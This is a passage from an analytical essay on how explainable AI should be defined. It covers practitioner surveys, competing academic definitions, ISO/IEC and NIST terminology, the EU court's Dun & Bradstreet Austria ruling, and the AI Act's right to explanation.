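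The 11% figure for definitions is less reliable than the 77% figure. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). If the model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would produce a figure close to 11% even if none of the papers had a definition. It might equally have missed some definitions. The question also asked for a *mathematical* definition, so a paper that carefully stated its aim in words would count as having none. But Moshkovitz and colleagues say a problem statement need not be purely mathematical, so more than 11% of papers may meet their standard.

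Still, the pattern was consistent across the six meetings in the sample, with 7% to 16% of papers giving a formal definition. In a further check of 2025 papers, the model found formal definitions in none of 79 from a computer-vision conference and about 4% of 108 from a language-processing conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common and Ehsan and Riedl publish much of their work, so the figures describe machine-learning researchers rather than the whole field.

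The lack of an agreed definition also affects the survey itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues use "XAI" for methods that explain a model after the fact, not for models that people can understand directly. But half of the 617 papers were presented as mainly about directly interpretable models, and only a quarter as mainly about after-the-fact explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that, without a formal definition, they can only rely on each paper's own description to tell whether it studies explainability. This makes the field hard to measure, because each author decides what belongs in it.

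For the second survey, they asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Of the 43 who replied, they set aside nine who had used only interpretable models. The remaining 34 named 40 different methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, and the 24 people who used it named 16 techniques between them.

Some of this variety is probably healthy, as Moshkovitz and colleagues admit, because people have different tasks. Other answers are harder to excuse. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Five had not checked whether their explanations were correct but expected them to be, because the explanations matched their existing beliefs. More people chose a method because it was easy to use (18) or popular (16) than because rigorous research supported it (10).

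Even so, 26 of the 34 said that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. People with good experiences may have been more willing to reply, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The group was also small and included 24 academics, so its answers are fairly weak evidence about industry.

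Whether any of this counts against pluralism depends on which definition is missing. Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish the general question of what an explanation is from the definition of a particular kind, such as a feature attribution. They also point to settings that nobody has given a clear meaning. For instance, the popular method LIME fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The user has to choose the size of that neighbourhood, but it isn't clear what aspect of the explanation this choice is meant to control. Similarly, changing the baseline in the loan example turned the applicant's income from a disadvantage into an advantage.

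Ehsan and Riedl's argument is about whether explainable AI as a whole needs a single definition. They also demand precision, so a researcher who publishes an attribution should still say what the numbers mean. Much of the trouble in the two surveys seems to come from this narrower kind of imprecision, which the field could fix without agreeing on what explainability is.

### A signal of progress

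Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that the field isn't mature enough for foundations, which is close to Ehsan and Riedl's worry about settling too early. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations that future methods could also use, not necessarily theorems about today's methods, many of which may be broken.

They also consider deep learning, where researchers found methods that worked long before they had a theory of why. They think XAI is unlikely to follow the same path, because in deep learning predictions visibly improved and researchers came to share benchmarks, whereas in XAI "we lack a clear empirical signal of progress". This lack of shared tests also weakens Ehsan and Riedl's comparison with "intelligence".

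But the signal in deep learning did not come from a definition either, so the contrast supports shared tests more than it supports a shared definition. A pluralist could accept that argument.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also reject a single universal benchmark, because tasks and users differ too much, though they ask what the "Imagenet" of XAI might be, after the image collection that vision researchers used to compare their systems. They propose finding automatic measures that predict how well people perform a particular task with an explanation. In the loan case, researchers could give some refused applicants a counterfactual and others the lender's letter, then count how many in each group won approval at the second attempt. If an automatic score predicted the result, other teams could use that score for the same task. Such tests would serve XAI much as the racetrack served the air tyre,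 by showing what works, though each test would cover only one task.

The two sides nearly agree on what a definition should contain. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify what they are explaining, to whom and for what use. In 2024 Ehsan and Riedl likewise asked authors to start from the stakeholders and their needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite other work by Ehsan and Riedl on human-centered XAI, but not the argument about definitions.

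Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, while Ehsan and Riedl leave it vague. Faithfulness also has more than one meaning. One test scrambles the model's parameters and checks whether the saliency map changes, as it should. Another alters the highlighted parts of the image and checks whether the output changes. A method can pass one test and fail the other, so "faithful" needs a definition as much as "explainable" does.

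Moshkovitz and colleagues end with a checklist for papers: a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a real application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. They don't expect any single paper to satisfy all five. But if reviewers required all five, the checklist could do the harm that Ehsan and Riedl feared. The record of colleagues' decisions got security analysts to use their firewall system, so it would do well on application and user evaluation. But it doesn't describe the model, so reviewers couldn't test its faithfulness.

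### Definitions with blanks to fill in

Some researchers have tried to write one definition that allows for the differences. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, combined several earlier definitions, hoping to support formal standards. They define an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. Their example is a smart coffee machine that might have to explain itself to a maintenance worker, a software developer or its owner.

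This is more specific than the 2019 definition, which left only the audience open. But someone still has to fill in the goal, and for the coffee machine Leue and colleagues suggest consumer satisfaction or trust. If a lender chose satisfaction, its incomplete letter could qualify, because it helps the applicant understand the refusal a little. Leue and colleagues also propose adding the correctness of explanations to the definition, which would probably constrain the lender more than all the blanks do.

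In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) set out to describe all explanation methods in one framework and defined explainability as the ability to produce and convey an account *meant* to help someone understand what happened. An account that is meant to help but fails therefore still counts as an explanation for Zhong, but not for Leue and colleagues. The two papers, both attempts at unification, appeared about two months apart.

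A definition can also settle an argument in advance. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Karimi, want researchers to move on from XAI. They complain that vague terms let its defenders stay "strategically flexible" when critics test their claims, which is a fair warning to pluralists. They offer provisional definitions for their own use, not universal ones. In their glossary, however, XAI explains a black box with a second, approximate model or with estimates of each variable's importance, and such an explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If it were completely faithful, they say, the original model would no longer be a black box and would need no XAI. On that definition, XAI can never produce an explanation that people know to be faithful. Anyone who adopted it as the field's standard would concede much of the case against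 XAI before examining any methods.

Other researchers take the pluralist side. *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation* (2024) states that XAI has no generally accepted definition "and there cannot be" one, which is a stronger claim than any Ehsan and Riedl made. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) take a more practical approach in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*. They draw on Ehsan and Riedl's other work, do not strictly separate explainability from interpretability, and ask designers to decide who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. A doctor and a patient would then get different explanations of the same prediction. This approach is pluralist in practice, but it does not include a theory of when the field should settle on a definition.

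Ehsan and Riedl have meanwhile written a definition of their own. In *Explainability pitfalls* (2024), they introduced the term "explainability pitfalls" for harmful effects that arise although nobody meant to deceive the user, as distinct from *dark patterns*, which designers create to manipulate people. The unwarranted faith in numbers that they found in the robot experiment seems to be such a pitfall. They present the definition as a first step towards strategies for adopting explainable AI safely. Evidently they don't think that defining a term early always stifles research, and a name for one kind of harm excludes much less than a definition of the whole field.

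## Definitions set by standards bodies and courts

A company that must by law explain its decisions needs to know what the explanation has to include, even if researchers disagree about explainability. Since Ehsan and Riedl first warned against forcing agreement, a standards committee has defined the word, and the EU's highest court has ruled on what a company must tell a customer after an automated refusal.

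### The ISO/IEC definition

The committee produced ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification known as TS 6254. ISO and IEC are international organisations that write standards together with national standards bodies. They publish technical specifications when a subject is still developing, or when they expect agreement on a full international standard later. A specification does not need the wider vote of national bodies that a full standard needs, and nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. Germany's standards institute lists the document as a *Vornorm*, or pre-standard. This provisional format is compatible with Ehsan and Riedl's objection, which was to settling the matter "at this stage".

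ISO/IEC define a system as explainable if it allows "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for what it does. Like the 2019 definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, this one doesn't specify the audience. In the introduction, ISO/IEC complain of "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, which they attribute to the number of groups contributing to it. They leave the inconsistency unresolved and use explainability as an umbrella term, so that companies can find suitable methods whichever word a regulation uses.

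ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025 has no entry for "interpretability" alone, although the word is in its title. It does define *intrinsic interpretability*, which a model has if its criteria and decision process are intelligible from its structure or content. The lender's scoring rule qualifies, but a model with millions of parameters usually doesn't, even if anyone may inspect them. So only some models are intrinsically interpretable, while any system can be explainable, and explainability always depends on the audience.

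The most useful distinction in the ISO/IEC draft is between two kinds of reason, a *rationale* and a *justification*. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives enough information to choose that decision, without assuming what actually caused it. ISO/IEC gives separate names to two things that researchers had both been calling explanations, and allows an explanation to express either one.

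In these terms, the sentences Ehsan and Riedl's program produced for *Frogger* seem to be justifications, although the two researchers called them rationales. More seriously, under the draft a fluent text can count as an explanation even if it has nothing to do with how the system reached its decision.

The draft does offer a partial check, *behavioural accuracy*, which measures how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Suppose a reader concludes from the lender's letter that two missed payments always mean refusal. That reader would expect the lender to refuse someone with an income of 50,000 and two missed payments, but this applicant scores 10 − 6 = 4 and gets the loan. The letter therefore does badly on this measure. But a text could lead readers to predict every decision correctly and still give the wrong causes, and the draft's definition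 of an explanation doesn't require even the predictions to be right.

TS 6254 is more specific about people. One clause lists the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, with a separate heading for the *AI subject*, such as a refused loan applicant. ISO/IEC count people as stakeholders even if they only perceive themselves to be affected. A developer may want an explanation to find a bug, and a user may want one to decide how far to rely on the system. The methods come later, arranged by technical type: empirical analysis, methods applied after training, models with interpretable parts, and systems designed to produce explanations. The reader gets from an objective to a method through a list of properties, such as the audience's expertise and the completeness and form of the explanation. This is close to Ehsan and Riedl's 2024 advice to start from the stakeholders.

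The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the terms differently. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is also voluntary, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. In the loan example, the scoring rule would be a matter of explainability, and the meaning of a score of 2 would be a matter of interpretability. Most of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used the terms in nearly the opposite way. The ISO/IEC draft, like those experts, ties intrinsic interpretability to the inside of the model, so an engineer who follows both NIST and ISO/IEC would have to translate between their definitions.

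NIST's earlier *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) deals with faithfulness better than the ISO/IEC draft does. One principle is that the audience should be able to understand an explanation, and another is that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The lender's letter could meet the first principle without meeting the second.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

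The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is a judgment on the GDPR. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract at €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The company had already provided a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it argued in court that trade secrecy excused it from adding more. It lost in 2019 but still added nothing. The City of Vienna, whose job was to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, and CK sued again.

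The information was also apparently wrong. According to the Vienna court that heard the new case, it showed that CK had very good credit, while the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she couldn't pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert thought the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

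The Court of Justice began with the phrase "meaningful information", whose wording differs between the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian word that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it should be important. The German and English words can refer to intelligibility as well as value. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary. This is a strict kind of pluralism, because a company can't satisfy one meaning and ignore the others, for example by sending a letter that is intelligible but useless.

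The Court then considered what the information is for. The GDPR gives people the right to state their view of certain solely automated decisions and to contest them, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The Court concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, says the judgment unexpectedly resolved the debate over whether EU law contained such a right.

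The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so the formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself. In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarizes the requirement by saying that the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision".

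The Court suggested one way to do this, which was to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation in all but name. A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, makes the connection with research on counterfactuals and calls this a good method. (The translated title is too strong. The company need not disclose the whole algorithm, but the Court didn't forbid it to.)

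The hypothetical lender's letter would probably fail the Court's test because it leaves out income, so the applicant can't tell which of their data the lender used. A letter with both counterfactuals would do much better. But the Court did not specify which changes a company has to report, and the choice depends on what the applicant wants to do. If the lender has wrongly recorded a missed payment, the counterfactual about missed payments shows that the error is worth contesting. An applicant whose records are correct and who wants to do better next time needs to know about income. The Court's reasoning is mainly about contesting decisions, so it gives this applicant less to rely on.

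In these cases, the words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful, a question the ISO/IEC draft leaves open. If the Vienna court's account is right, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the real result and why that differed from the more favorable one it sent CK. A justification that left out the real causes could count as an explanation under the ISO/IEC draft and still break the law, even though ISO/IEC wrote TS 6254 partly to help companies comply with regulations.

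CK may still be unable to check the explanation herself. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had generally denied people access in such cases, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion. A judge might therefore see a formula while the customer gets a short account in plain language, but that account still has to describe the procedure the company actually used.

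### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a person makes the final decision. Under Article 86, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, people can ask the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, a list that includes credit assessment, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

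Article 86 calls for a different explanation from the one CK sought. If a clerk at the lender makes the decision after looking at the score, the applicant could ask how much the score counted and what else the clerk considered. Even a perfect account of the scoring rule wouldn't answer those questions. The article is closer to Ehsan's view that explainability extends beyond the model to the organisation around it.

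It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. It did not change Article 86, so going by the dates alone, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application.

However, the amended Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. Read literally, the Act prevents refused applicants from relying on Article 86 before December 2027, and lets a lender avoid it for longer by not significantly changing an old system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court might well read the exemption more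 narrowly, since the delay was meant to address the burden of the technical requirements, not people's right to ask for an explanation.

### Fixing a word and fixing a duty

None of this amounts to closure in SCOT's sense, since ISO/IEC themselves describe the terminology as inconsistent. Their definition is meant for anyone who wants to use it, and it accommodates them all by leaving open both the audience and the kind of reason. A lender that advertised its compliance with TS 6254 would be attempting rhetorical closure, much as the makers of the Facile bicycle did when they advertised it as "almost absolutely safe."

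The Court of Justice ruled much more narrowly and firmly, setting a duty towards people subject to solely automated decisions, mainly so that they can contest those decisions. Other courts in the EU have to follow its interpretation, even if credit agencies disagree with it. But the judgment doesn't apply to an engineer who uses saliency maps to debug a network.

The two processes also had different participants. National standards bodies work on ISO/IEC documents through technical committees, so the loan applicant has a heading in TS 6254 but no direct vote on it. In the court case, only six participants submitted arguments: CK, Dun & Bradstreet, the Spanish, Dutch and Polish governments, and the European Commission. CK was the refused customer, the kind of person missing from Ehsan and Riedl's two examples, though she had to wait more than five years after the 2019 ruling for the Court's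 answer. No research group took part, but scholarship may have had some indirect influence. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, read "meaningful" in a way that AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, likened to a reading the legal scholars Selbst and Powles had proposed in 2017.

The case supports Ehsan and Riedl in that CK got a firm standard without anyone having to define explainability for the whole field. But she got it because the Court would not let the company decide what counted as meaningful. Ehsan and Riedl's advice to serve the goals of "the relevant social group" might not have helped her as much, since the company had goals too.

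Ehsan and Riedl feared that researchers would be told what they may study. Neither the judgment nor Article 86 does this, and TS 6254 is voluntary. The AI Act also exempts AI that people develop and use solely for scientific research, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leue and colleagues and Zhong both published new definitions in 2026, after TS 6254 appeared. Commercial pressure seems the likelier danger. If lenders find that counterfactuals satisfy the courts, they may have little reason to pay for methods that reveal more about the model. Such an effect would be hard to see yet, because TS 6254 is little more than a year old and the judgment is less than two years old.
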